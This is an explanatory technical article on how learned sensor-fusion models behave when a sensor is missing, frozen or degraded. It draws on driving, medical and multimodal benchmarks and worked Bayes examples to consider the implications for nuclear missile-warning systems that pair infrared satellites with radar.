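# How learned sensor-fusion models behave when a sensor is missing or degraded, and what that would mean for nuclear missile warning

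## What does a fusion network combine, and how can a sensor go missing?

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of what is happening. A driverless car combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A hospital may combine several types of scan of the same brain, and a missile-warning centre combines data from infrared satellites and radar. For a long time, engineers wrote the rules for combining measurements by hand. Increasingly, they train a neural network on examples, and the training determines how much each input counts.

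Researchers call each kind of sensor data a modality. A learned fusion model is a neural network trained to turn several modalities into one output, such as "pedestrian" or "attack", usually with a probability attached.

Engineers combine different kinds of sensors so that each can make up for the others' weaknesses. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of fusion for vehicles, rates both cameras and lidar as poor in fog. Radar works well in fog, rain and darkness, but its picture is too coarse for recognizing objects in detail. Engineers usually design and train a fusion model on the assumption that all its sensors will be present, so problems arise when one drops out. Experiments on this problem come from driving, medicine, wireless networks and models that handle images together with text. Nobody has published one on strategic warning data, so anything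 these experiments suggest about nuclear warning is inference and deserves less weight than their measurements.

### From raw data to a probability

*Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example of a fusion system, which aims a narrow beam from a roadside radio mast at a passing car. The model picks one of the mast's 64 beams using a camera and a lidar on the mast and the car's own GPS position.

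Each modality's data first goes through its own encoder, a network that reduces raw data to a list of numbers called features. The camera's encoder receives frames shrunk to 150 by 150 pixels, and the lidar's receives a bird's-eye picture made from the laser points. A merging stage then joins the lists of features, in this case by placing them end to end. An output network uses the joined list to give each of the 64 beams a probability. Wei and colleagues write the same three steps as Fᵢ = E(Dᵢ), R = G(F₁, …, Fₘ) and Z = H(R), where Dᵢ is the raw data from sensor i, E the encoder, G the merging stage, H the output stage and Z the fused result.

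The output stage produces a raw score for each possible answer, and a standard function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If a warning model with two possible answers scores "attack" at 3.0 and "no attack" at 0.8, the powers are about 20.1 and 2.2, so "attack" gets 90 percent and "no attack" 10 percent.

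Designers can also merge sensor data at other points. Data-level fusion joins the raw readings before any encoder processes them. Feature-level fusion joins the encoders' outputs, as the radio mast does. Decision-level fusion gives each sensor its own complete model and combines only the models' final decisions. Wei and colleagues describe feature-level fusion as the most widely used. Papers use the names inconsistently. Hosseini and colleagues call their design "late fusion", a term that Wei and colleagues reserve for decision-level fusion.

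The choice of merging point affects how the model treats bad data from a failing sensor. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (2026) points out that a merging stage that only places features end to end cannot give a noisy input less weight. Its weights are fixed after training, so a sensor that began producing bad data this morning counts as much as it did yesterday. Gated fusion instead computes a new weight for each input every time the model runs.

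The level at which a network fuses its sensors also affects what a person can check afterwards. Decision-level fusion produces a separate decision for each sensor, which an operator could read, but feature-level fusion produces no such decisions unless the designers add them. Hosseini and colleagues do attach a separate prediction output to each encoder, but they do so to improve training and keep one strong modality from crowding out the rest.

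### Forms of loss

A modality is missing when a model was built to use its data but receives none at the moment of use. A degraded modality still delivers data, but they are noisy, partial, late, frozen or false. Most causes are ordinary. *CyIN* (2026) lists sensor failure, hardware faults, environmental disturbances and transmission problems, along with privacy limits that keep data from a model even when the sensor works.

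In a total loss, every frame is missing, for example because the camera on the mast has broken. In a partial view, the sensor works but something blocks part of the scene, such as a lorry parked in front of the lidar that hides half the street. Noise is the grain in a camera image taken in bad light.

Delay affects even Hosseini and colleagues' ordinary data. Each sample holds five successive camera and lidar frames but only the first two GPS positions, from which the researchers extrapolate the other three. Filling a gap with an estimate based on the remaining data is called imputation. Their "clean" condition, in which every sensor is working, therefore already includes some estimated GPS positions.

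A frozen frame is harder to detect. If the video link stalls, the software may keep passing on the last picture it received, which is real and sharp but out of date. On an empty road, nobody could tell it from a live picture.

The best-known example of false data comes from missile warning itself. On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts displayed a massive Soviet nuclear strike. Somebody had loaded a training tape into the computer that ran the warning programs, as Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, because the false data entered the system after them. The data were convincing because the tape's makers had designed them to look like an attack.

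Whether the model gets a signal that an input is missing matters as much as the form the loss takes. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) marks an absent input with the symbol ⊥, meaning "nothing here". A network cannot compute with that symbol, so programmers replace it with a block of zeros (zero-filling), a special masking token, or a stand-in learned in training. *BALM* (2026) pairs zero-filling with a flag for each modality, 1 for present and 0 for absent. This list of flags is called an availability mask. For a warning system with working satellites and a dead radar, the mask would be "infrared 1, radar 0".

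In an experiment the flag is always right, because the researcher who removes the modality also sets the flag. In the field, other equipment has to detect the loss first. A simple check for incoming data would detect a power cut, but it would leave the flag at 1 if the frame froze or the data were false, since data would still be arriving on schedule. A yes/no flag also has no setting for a sensor with half its view hidden.

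Without a flag, zeros are ambiguous. A block of zeros may mean that the camera is broken, but a working camera in a dark tunnel produces roughly the same output. The problem is worse for radar, because its normal reading is an empty sky.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own top answer. Calibration is how closely that probability matches the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model raises 100 alarms, each at 90 percent confidence. If the model is well calibrated, about 90 of them are real. If only 70 are real, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and an operator who trusted its confidence would get 30 false alarms instead of the expected 10.

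Calibration is measured over a group of answers, so the result depends on which answers are in the group. Suppose a model raises 1,000 alarms, each with 90 percent confidence. Every sensor is working for 900 of them, and 828 of those, or 92 percent, are right. One sensor is out for the other 100, and 70 of those are right. In total, 898 of the 1,000 alarms are right, which is close to the stated 90 percent. The model therefore appears well calibrated overall, even though its stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high when a sensor is out.

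When a modality is missing, how far a fusion model's confidence should fall depends on how much that modality contributed that the others could not. If two cameras point at the same junction, losing one removes very little information, and confidence should hardly change. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that a model which copes with an absent modality but leaves its stated uncertainty unchanged is miscalibrated by definition, since it now works from less information. Missile warning systems are deliberately designed so that each modality contributes a lot that the others cannot.

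### What satellites and radars observe

An intercontinental ballistic missile flies for 25 to 30 minutes, burning its engines for the first few minutes and coasting for the rest. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the exhaust plume while the engines burn. The main American system, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), has six satellites in geostationary orbit, according to Reuters's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). Its sensors detect short-wave and mid-wave infrared and image the whole Earth every ten seconds. CSIS, in *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, expects them to be the first American sensors to register a launch.

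Even so, detection is not instant. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the older generation of American satellites looks at wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb. The absorption darkens sunlit clouds, which prevents many false alarms, but it also hides the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, which takes about a minute. The signal comes from the exhaust, so it fades once the engines stop.

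Ground radars send out radio pulses and record the echoes from the missile's body or its warheads, whether or not an engine is burning. The U.S. Space Force's fact sheet *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* describes systems that track many objects at once and calculate where each came from and where it will land. Trained staff make the final check on whether a warning is valid. Radar's weakness is that a missile from another continent stays below the horizon for much of its flight. According to Forden, Podvig and Postol, radar alone might have given Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide what to do, and satellites were meant to extend that to perhaps 30.

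So in an intercontinental attack, the two kinds of evidence arrive about 15 minutes apart. For most of that interval, a radar that detects nothing may be working perfectly.

### Why warning centres want both

Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a missile attack with two sensor types that rely on different physics, normally infrared and radar. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper on accidental nuclear war, writes that its purpose is to screen out alarms that arise in only one of the two. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes a 2011 American instruction that bases warning capability on infrared and radar together and includes a colour code for lost sensor coverage. Coverage is the part of the threat area that working sensors can observe.

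Combining sensors that rely on different physics helps because a single cause seldom produces errors in both. On 26 September 1983, the sun, a Soviet satellite and the American missile fields lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared detector. The system reported five launches. Sunlight on a cloud produces no radar echo, so Soviet radars would have shown nothing, but the officers on duty could not have been sure the alarm was false until the missiles were due to appear over the horizon. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged it false without radar evidence, reasoning that a country starting a nuclear war would launch more than five missiles.

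In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway whose speed and altitude resembled those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket was actually carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Russian satellites watching the missile fields in the continental United States showed no launches, and Forden, Podvig and Postol think this reassured Moscow.

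The difference in what the two sensor types physically measure explains only part of their often-cited success in 1995. The rocket was real and had a plume, so an infrared satellite with a view of it could have registered it as a launch. The satellites were useful because they were watching a different place. They could not rule out a Trident attack from the Atlantic or the Pacific, since Russia had no reliable satellite view of those waters.

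Barrett names two kinds of false alarm that dual phenomenology does not stop. One is a real launch that looks like an attack to both sensor types, such as a long-range missile with a conventional warhead. The other starts outside the sensors. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American displays show two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. The 1979 training tape incident was also of this kind. In both incidents, officers checked the raw sensor data and found no attack. They could do this because the sensor data existed separately from the display.

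A learned fusion model could remove that separation. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, raise this problem in connection with Chinese research on combining sensor data for missile detection. They argue that once a system has merged its inputs into one verdict, it is harder to trace a detection back to the sensor that made it. Under time pressure, operators might rely on a high-confidence fused verdict instead of agreement between two independent systems. They also say that fusion and dual phenomenology can coexist, for instance if the fused verdict stays advisory and each sensor type still has its own assessment.

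Suppose a screen shows "attack, 93 percent". The satellites and radar may both have detected missiles, or only the satellites may have, because the missiles are still below the radar's horizon. The radar may instead have been down for an hour, with zeros replacing its data, or its link may have stalled, so that the model is still receiving an old frame of empty sky. An officer with separate access to both sensors could tell at least some of these situations apart. What can an officer conclude from the fused verdict alone when one of the two sensor types is missing?

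## Why does the network still give an answer when a sensor is gone?

A trained network produces a verdict whether or not the radar data arrived, so an officer can conclude very little from the fused verdict alone. The network is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Every input position must hold a number, but any set of numbers, even a block of zeros, produces scores. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so if the only possible answers are "attack" and "no attack", no probability is left for "data missing".

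The network gives an answer even if every sensor is dead. Most layers add fixed numbers, called biases, to their results, so an input of all zeros still produces scores, and the screen still shows a percentage. Nuclear attacks are extremely rare, so a model with no data ought to report a probability close to zero. A well-calibrated 50 percent would mean that the model had received strong evidence of an attack, not that its data was missing.

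Designers can add an output that shows when evidence is missing. Moayedikia gives each modality its own output, including a score called vacuity, which is higher when the modality supplies less evidence. The rule that merges these outputs then ignores an absent modality.

### Averaging over what the sensor might have shown

Let x₁ be the infrared data, x₂ the radar data and y the answer. With both sensors working, a good model estimates p(y | x₁, x₂), the probability of each answer given both kinds of data. Without the radar, the quantity to estimate is p(y | x₁), the probability given the infrared data alone. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, derive one from the other:

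p(y | x₁) = Σ p(y | x₁, x₂) × p(x₂ | x₁), summed over every possible x₂

The calculation finds the answer the full model would give for each reading the radar might have given. It then averages those answers, weighting each by how likely its reading is, given the infrared data. Statisticians call this marginalisation.

Filling the gap with a single best guess generally gives a different result from averaging the predictions for every value the missing reading could have had. Josse and colleagues show this with a model that has to predict the square of a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the number is missing and its average, 1/2, is filled in, the model predicts 1/4. The best prediction is 1/3, the average of all the possible squares. The two results differ because squaring is not a straight-line function, and neither is a neural network.

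Nobody can list every image a sensor might have produced, so a practical system has to draw samples. *Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2026) describes a model called PRIMO, which uses a short list of numbers to represent whatever the missing modality would have contributed to the prediction. PRIMO draws many versions of the list that fit the remaining data, makes a prediction with each one and averages the results. The spread of the predictions shows how much the missing modality could have changed the answer. In hospital records, patients' demographic details were enough to predict death, but diagnosing respiratory disease depended on the clinical measurements.

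*Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (2026) uses a related method that averages over the fused features the network might have computed. It assumes that those features follow a bell curve within each class, which keeps the mathematics manageable. All such methods need a good estimate of what the missing sensor would probably have shown. For missile warning, that estimate would have to come from simulations and test launches, since nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack with both kinds of sensor.

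### An infrared alarm with the radar dead

A small example shows how much the treatment of a dead radar can matter. The figures are invented for illustration. Before any data arrive, the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000. The infrared system raises an alarm with probability 0.98 if an attack is under way and 0.001 otherwise. By the time any missiles should be above the radar's horizon, the radar shows a track with probability 0.95 under attack and 0.01 otherwise. Given whether an attack is under way, the two sensors' readings are independent.

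Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of that evidence under attack divided by its probability otherwise. For the infrared alarm it is 0.98 / 0.001 = 980, which raises the odds of attack from 1:1,000 to 0.98:1. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability of attack is 0.98 / 1.98, or about 49.5 percent. The dead radar supplies no evidence, so it adds no ratio to the calculation.

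Suppose instead that the software fills the radar input with zeros and the model treats them as "no track". A working radar shows no track in 5 percent of attacks and 99 percent of other cases, so the ratio is 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05. The probability of attack falls to 4.7 percent. If the model fills in a radar track that was never observed, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 and the probability rises to 98.9 percent.

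| How the model treats the dead radar | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0.98 to 1 | 49.5% |
| As "no track" | 0.0505 | 0.0495 to 1 | 4.7% |
| As "track" | 95 | 93.1 to 1 | 98.9% |

Marginalisation gives the same 49.5 percent. After the infrared alarm, a working radar would show a track with probability 0.495 × 0.95 + 0.505 × 0.01, or 47.5 percent. So the model should weight the answer with a track (98.9 percent) by 0.475 and the answer without a track (4.7 percent) by 0.525, which averages out at 49.5 percent.

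Both wrong answers would be correct if the radar had really reported what the model assumed, so an officer could not spot the mistake by looking at the number. At 4.7 percent, the model has in effect treated a dead radar as evidence against the satellite data, while at 98.9 percent it has treated an invented radar track as confirmation. The model could only have derived that track from infrared data it had already counted.

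The 49.5 percent figure also assumes that the outage is unrelated to whether an attack is under way. Josse and colleagues construct a case in which the fact that a value is missing helps predict the answer, and there every method of filling in the value fails unless the model also receives an input marking it as missing. Missile warning may well be such a case, because an attacker has a reason to disable the radars first. Nobody has the data to measure how much more likely a radar outage is during an attack, but if it were ten times as likely (a likelihood ratio of 10), the probability of attack would be 90.7 percent.

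### "Saw nothing" and "did not look"

The gap between 49.5 and 4.7 percent comes entirely from the two possible meanings of an empty radar input. An empty input is strong evidence against an attack if the radar was scanning and detected nothing, but it is no evidence if the radar was not scanning.

Conventional tracking systems use a formula to distinguish a sensor that detects nothing from one that is missing. Engineers call the absence of detections "negative information". LeGrand and Ferrari (2020), in *The Role of Bounded Fields-of-View and Negative Information in Finite Set Statistics*, incorporate it by calculating which area the sensor can observe. In the standard method, described in *Distributed Multi-sensor Multi-view Fusion based on Generalized Covariance Intersection* (Li, Battistelli and colleagues, 2019), a tracker keeps an estimate of how many targets are in each place. When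 the sensor reports nothing, the tracker multiplies the estimate for each place by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the sensor would have detected a target there.

In the simulation, the probability of detection, p, is 0.98 inside the sensor's field of view and zero outside it. An empty report therefore cuts the estimate to 2 percent of its earlier value inside the field of view and leaves it unchanged outside. For a failed radar, p is zero everywhere. It is also zero for a working radar while the target is still below the horizon, so an empty radar report should barely affect the verdict early in an intercontinental attack.

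Conventional systems can still lose this distinction when they merge their sensors' estimates. Li and colleagues simulated two sensors, each with a target in view that the other could not see. A widely used merging rule multiplies the two estimates. Each sensor's estimate was close to zero outside its field of view, so the product was close to zero there too. The merged system tracked the targets much worse than a single sensor did.

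A fusion method can also make the opposite error and treat a working sensor as missing. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) combines pedestrian detections from an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. It multiplies the two detectors' probabilities, divides by the prior probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which is Bayes' rule again. With equal priors, detections at 80 and 70 percent combine to about 90 percent. If only one detector finds the person, the method treats the other as missing and leaves it out.

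That is reasonable at night, when an ordinary camera often misses people. But in good light, a working camera's failure to detect anyone is evidence that nobody is there, and the method ignores it. In the missile example, the same rule would leave the verdict at 49.5 percent, even though a working radar that detected nothing should have lowered it to 4.7 percent.

This ambiguity also arises in the lidar data used in driving research. A lidar records a point wherever its laser hits something. A place without points may be empty space that the laser passed through, or it may be hidden behind a lorry. In *What You See is What You Get*, Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) traced each beam from the sensor to the point it hit and labelled every small block of space as occupied, free or unknown. When they gave a detector this map as an extra input, it found objects significantly more accurately on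 a standard driving dataset.

Training data can also mislabel unobserved space as empty. *Occ3D* (2023), a benchmark for mapping the space around a car, notes that blocks of space the laser never reached can be labeled "free". It labels them "unobserved" instead and leaves them out of the scoring. A network trained on the uncorrected labels would learn to treat unobserved space as empty.

### What zeros do inside the network

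When zeros replace the radar data, a network that has learned the function f computes f(x₁, 0). This is its output for one particular radar input rather than an average over possible radar inputs. Whether it is close to p(y | x₁) depends on what zeros represented in training.

A zero inserted in place of a missing reading may also be an ordinary reading. In a list of radar tracks, it means an empty sky. Many systems also rescale their inputs so that the average reading becomes zero, and a zero inserted after that step is the same as an average reading.

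Training with outages does not remove the problem if the fill value is also a common reading. Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, worked out what a sufficiently flexible model learns from unlimited data of this kind. When it receives the fill value, it gives a weighted average of the right answer for a missing sensor and the right answer for a working sensor with that reading. The weight on "missing" is

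α = η / (η + q)

where η is the probability that the sensor is missing and q the probability that it is working and happens to give the fill value, both in view of the other data.

In the missile example, suppose the radar is out 1 percent of the time and the software records each outage as "no track". After an infrared alarm, a working radar shows no track 52.5 percent of the time, so q is 0.99 × 0.525, or 0.52, and α is about 0.019. The model then gives 5.6 percent whenever the radar input is "no track". That is slightly too high when the radar is working and far below the correct 49.5 percent when it is out. Even if the radar were out 10 percent of the time, the model's answer would rise only to 12.5 percent. If the software used a separate code for "no data", α would be 1 for that code and the model could learn the correct answer.

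Bertsimas and colleagues therefore recommend making fill values as conspicuous as possible, whereas statisticians normally try to fill gaps with plausible values. Their experiments only partly support this recommendation. On 41 datasets, they compared treating "missing" as a separate category with filling in the most common value. Filling in the most common value clearly reduced accuracy when the outcomes were simulated, but it made no significant difference with real outcomes.

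Theory supports zero-filling when readings are continuous, because a real measurement almost never equals the fill value exactly, so a flexible model can learn that this value means "missing". *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) proves that almost any way of filling gaps allows the best possible predictions if the model is flexible enough and learns from data filled in the same way. Raw radar signals always contain some noise, so a block of exact zeros would stand out. But if the radar passes on only a list of tracks, an empty list from a working radar is identical to the zeros filled in for a missing one.

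These proofs also assume unlimited training data, and the distinction can be hard to learn in practice. *Sparsity Invariant CNNs* (2017) examines image networks that receive measurements for only some pixels. These networks performed poorly even when given a mask showing which pixels had measurements. A patch of three by three pixels has 512 patterns of present and missing values, and the number doubles with each extra pixel. Losing whole sensors is simpler in this respect, since a system with two sensors has only three patterns in which at least one works.

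If the designers trained the network only on complete data, the training set may also have contained no examples of a zeroed radar input alongside an infrared alarm. Josse and colleagues class this as a shift between training and test data, which their guarantees do not cover. In that case, training has not constrained f(x₁, 0), so the output could be near 4.7 percent, near 98.9 percent or anywhere else.

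Even zeros that seem harmless can shift every feature the network computes later. Each unit in a layer adds up its weighted inputs, so removing inputs changes the total. In *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove that in a simplified network without biases or non-linear steps, the average output is proportional to the share of inputs present, so it halves when half the inputs are missing. They found a similar effect in a realistic network that predicted deaths in hospital. When they hid different numbers of one randomly chosen patient's test results, the predicted probability of death rose with the number of results the network received.

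Standard techniques for keeping features within a steady range did not fix this. In five disease-prediction tasks, batch normalisation lowered the scores every time and layer normalisation made little difference. Dividing the inputs by the number of values present raised all five scores. But the theory assumes that missing values are scattered at random. A lost radar removes a block of related inputs at once, and simple rescaling may not correct for that.

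### How training makes one branch depend on another

Losing the radar can alter the infrared evidence that reaches the output, even when the infrared sensor and encoder still work. In many fusion networks, the branches exchange information before the final stage, often through attention. The network splits each modality's features into tokens, which are lists of numbers for small pieces of the input. It scores how relevant each token is to each other token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to mix the tokens. An infrared token can therefore take in information from the radar. Training with the radar always present does not push the network to build infrared features that also work without it.

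A blank token still takes part in this exchange. Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, notes that a token of zeros gets a score of zero, which softmax turns into e⁰ = 1 before dividing by the total. Suppose the infrared tokens together contribute 4 to the total. One blank radar token reduces each infrared weight to four fifths of its earlier value, and twenty reduce it to one sixth. The infrared signal shrinks even though nothing is wrong with the infrared sensor. Biases, and the position codes that mark where each token belongs, can also make a blank token non-zero, so that it adds content of its own.

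Shared normalisation links the branches more directly. One of the models that Hosseini and colleagues use for comparison joins the camera and lidar values at each point of the picture into one list and scales the list to length 1. In an invented example, the camera values have length 0.5 and the lidar values 1.2, so the combined length is 1.3 and the model divides every value by that. If the lidar values become zero, it divides by 0.5 instead, which makes the camera values 2.6 times as large as before, although the camera's picture has not changed.

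*Do More Modalities Always Help?* looks for signs of such dependence inside trained models. It compares models trained on text and images with matching models trained on text alone, measuring the angle between the main input directions of corresponding layers. Across 27 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with larger losses when the image was missing, with a correlation of 0.91. In one model that used attention between text and image, the angle was about 16 degrees in a layer where the two modalities interact and at most 2 degrees in the final classifier. The correlation alone does not show that the dependence causes the losses, but rotating a single layer back towards its text-only counterpart improved the models' performance without the image, which suggests that the dependence causes some of them.

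In at least 26 of the 27 combinations, the model trained on both text and images did worse without the image than the model trained only on text. Both models had only the text to work from, so the missing image cannot explain the difference. The text-only model estimates p(y | x₁) directly, and the other model's output with a blank image, f(x₁, blank), was a worse substitute for that estimate.

Some designs leave a missing modality out of the calculation. *AMBER* (2025), a system for aiming radio beams, uses an attention mask to stop the merging stage from reading missing modalities. *Latent World Recovery for Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) calculates the merging weights over only the available modalities, in both training and use, so the network is trained on incomplete sets. *Missing-Token Prompted Reliability-Aware Fusion for Robust Polyglot Speaker Identification*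 (2026) instead replaces the missing input with a learned token that stands for "no face available".

*CoPoE* (2026), a method for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, also makes its internal estimate less certain when data are missing. Each available modality supplies an estimate and a precision, which is one divided by the variance. The method adds these precisions to the precision of a prior estimate, and a missing modality adds nothing. If the prior has precision 1 and two modalities have precision 4 each, the total is 9 with both modalities and 5 with one, so losing one raises the variance from 1/9 to 1/5.

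All these designs depend on a correct availability mask, but a radar that kept sending a frozen frame would still be marked as available. Even a model that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would treat an old frame of empty sky as a new "no track" report and lower the probability of attack from 49.5 to 4.7 percent.

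## How much accuracy is lost, and how much does training for the loss recover?

The complete loss of a sensor is the easiest to study, because researchers can delete that sensor's data from a test set and rerun the model. In these experiments, the results range from almost no loss of accuracy to total failure.

An earlier generation of driving systems normally failed completely without lidar. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) compared three detectors that combine lidar with cameras. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it with a class, such as "car", and a confidence. Its score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there. On nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, the three detectors scored 46.9, 61.0 and 66.9 with every sensor working.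 With all the lidar points removed, they reported no objects and scored zero. The same happened on a second dataset.

The fusion detectors could not use the images from the working cameras, even though those images contained enough information to find many of the objects. A camera-only detector scored 34.9 on nuScenes. In *BEVFusion*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to the order of the steps. The detectors use lidar points, or candidate objects derived from them, to select which parts of the images to read, so they select nothing when the lidar points are missing.

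A detector that fails by returning an empty list of objects fails silently, because it returns the same list on an empty road. There are no confidence scores to check either, because each score belongs to a detected box. The car's path-planning program would treat the road ahead as clear. Counting the incoming lidar points would expose the failure immediately.

A missile-warning network could fail in the same way if it used radar tracks to select which infrared data to process. If the radar went down, the network would report no missiles, even with a bright exhaust plume in the satellite's view.

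### A camera branch that works without lidar

BEVFusion avoids this problem by giving each sensor its own path to a shared map. The camera branch estimates how far away each part of an image is and places the image features on a grid seen from above. The lidar branch fills a grid of the same size, and a merging stage joins the two. Liang and colleagues train each branch alone before they train the branches together, so the camera branch first learns to find objects without any lidar. They tried the design with three existing lidar networks, and it scored as follows on nuScenes:

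| Lidar network | Camera branch alone (mAP) | Lidar branch alone (mAP) | Both (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 22.9 | 35.1 | 53.5 |
| CenterPoint | 27.1 | 57.1 | 64.2 |
| TransFusion-L | 22.7 | 64.9 | 67.9 |

The single-sensor scores come from branches that the researchers trained and tested alone. They are a reasonable target for a fused model that has lost a sensor, but a fused model may fall short of them. In the TransFusion-L version, even a model that met the target would lose about 45 points without lidar and only 3 without cameras.

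The published failure tests of BEVFusion narrow the lidar's field of view instead of switching it off. With the lidar limited to a 120-degree sector, the TransFusion-L version of BEVFusion scored 41.5. The original TransFusion, one of the three detectors that scored zero without lidar, scored 21.0, only slightly above a lidar-only detector's 19.0.

Training for lidar loss helped only the newer design. Liang and colleagues hid the lidar points of randomly chosen objects, both in extra training and in the test. The extra training raised the score of BEVFusion with CenterPoint from 40.2 to 54.0, but the original TransFusion's score fell from 38.1 to 37.2. The 2022 benchmark contains a similar result for MVX-Net, another of the three older detectors. Extra training on simulated faults raised its average score under camera faults from 44.3 to 49.1 but lowered its score under lidar faults from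 26.4 to 24.6. Extra training can do little for a network in which the working sensor's data reach the output only through the failed sensor.

### Worse than a model that never had the sensor

A fused model may still use an independent branch poorly. In all 27 combinations of model and dataset in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, models trained on text and images did worse without the image than matching text-only models.

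The comparison splits the lost accuracy into two parts. The first is the gap between the full model and the text-only model, which reflects information that no model could use without the image. The rest is avoidable, since the text-only model does better than the full model when both get only text. The table shows both parts for models that use attention between text and image. Scores are F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

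| Task | Text and image | Text-only model | Image removed | Lost information | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence follow from a picture? | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| Is a meme hateful? | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 | 0.41 | 10.78 |
| Chest X-rays with text | 84.57 | 80.97 | 80.00 | 3.60 | 0.97 |

In the first two tasks, most of the lost accuracy was avoidable. For memes, adding the image to the text raised the score by less than half a point, yet removing the image lowered it by 11 points.

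These are among the worse cases. Across all 27 combinations, removing the image lowered scores by an average of 4.74 points, with losses ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. Models with more interaction between text and image tended to lose more, although the smallest loss came from a model with attention between the two.

The text-only score of 81.85 is high for a task that is supposed to need a picture. The wording of the sentences partly gives the answers away, which is a known flaw of this dataset. The researchers added controls for this flaw, and the pattern also held on a second dataset of multiple-choice questions about pictures. On those questions, the full model answered 50.8 percent correctly, a text-only model 47.2 percent, and the full model without its image 38.9 percent.

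This suggests that any system with two sensor types could keep a separate single-sensor model for each type and switch to it when the other type fails, provided something detects the failure. The 2022 benchmark also treats single-sensor performance as the minimum standard, so a fusion model with one failed sensor should do no worse than a model built for the other sensor alone.

### Losing channels at random

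Medical monitors have many channels, which fail in different combinations. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested six fusion architectures on nine medical and wearable-sensor datasets, in 810 runs. It removed 20 or 50 percent of the channels at random, always leaving at least one. It also removed channels from the training data at the same rate, so its results show the performance loss that remains after a model has trained with missing channels.

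They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On sleep recordings with half the channels missing, AUROC fell by an average of 0.024 for a design that separates shared from channel-specific features, 0.056 for designs that process each channel independently, and 0.089 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which a small routing network sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks.

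The mixture-of-experts group had the largest drop in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and removal rate. Both exceptions came from a dataset with only two channels, recorded by wrist sensors. But the grouping exaggerates this result. One of the models in the channel-independent group, MIRA, also contains a mixture of experts, and it lost only 0.022 on average over all the tests. FuseMoE, by far the largest model, also raises the mixture-of-experts group's average loss. It lost 0.049, while the other two models in the group lost 0.028 and 0.031.

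Zheng and colleagues also compared three models of similar size, one from each group. On heart recordings with half the channels missing, the mixture of experts again lost the most, 0.052, while the other two lost 0.039 and 0.028. But on the wrist-sensor data, its score rose slightly. The size of the loss varies with the design, but these experiments do not show that expert routing is the cause.

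AUROC can also understate the damage, because it measures only how well a model ranks cases, not the decisions it makes. When half the channels of a wearable activity tracker were missing, one model's AUROC fell from 0.930 to 0.876, while its F1 score, which depends on the decisions, fell from 0.631 to 0.479 (here on a scale from 0 to 1).

### The same answer every time

When very little data remains, a model may stop responding to its input. In *Senti-iFusion*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models that use words, voice and face to judge whether YouTube film reviewers are positive or negative. With 90 percent of the data missing, an older model called Self-MM labelled most clips "weakly negative". Its accuracy still looked good because many of the clips were weakly negative.

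An even clearer sign of collapse in the paper's results is that two different models had identical scores. With only the face available, Self-MM classified 42.23 percent of clips correctly as positive or negative, with an F1 score of 0.2507. DMD had the same two scores with only the voice, and again with voice and face together.

A model that gives every clip the same answer is right as often as that answer occurs. If it occurs in a share p of the clips, accuracy is p, and the F1 score, averaged over the two classes by size, is

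F1 = 2p² / (1 + p)

For p = 0.4223 this gives 0.251, which matches the reported score. Both models had almost certainly begun giving the same answer to every clip.

A third model, LNLN, scored 57.77 percent both with only the voice and with only the face. That is exactly the remaining share of the clips, and its F1 score also fits the formula, so LNLN was apparently giving every clip the same answer, the opposite of the one the other two models gave. Its accuracy is 15 points higher than theirs, even though none of the three models could distinguish between clips.

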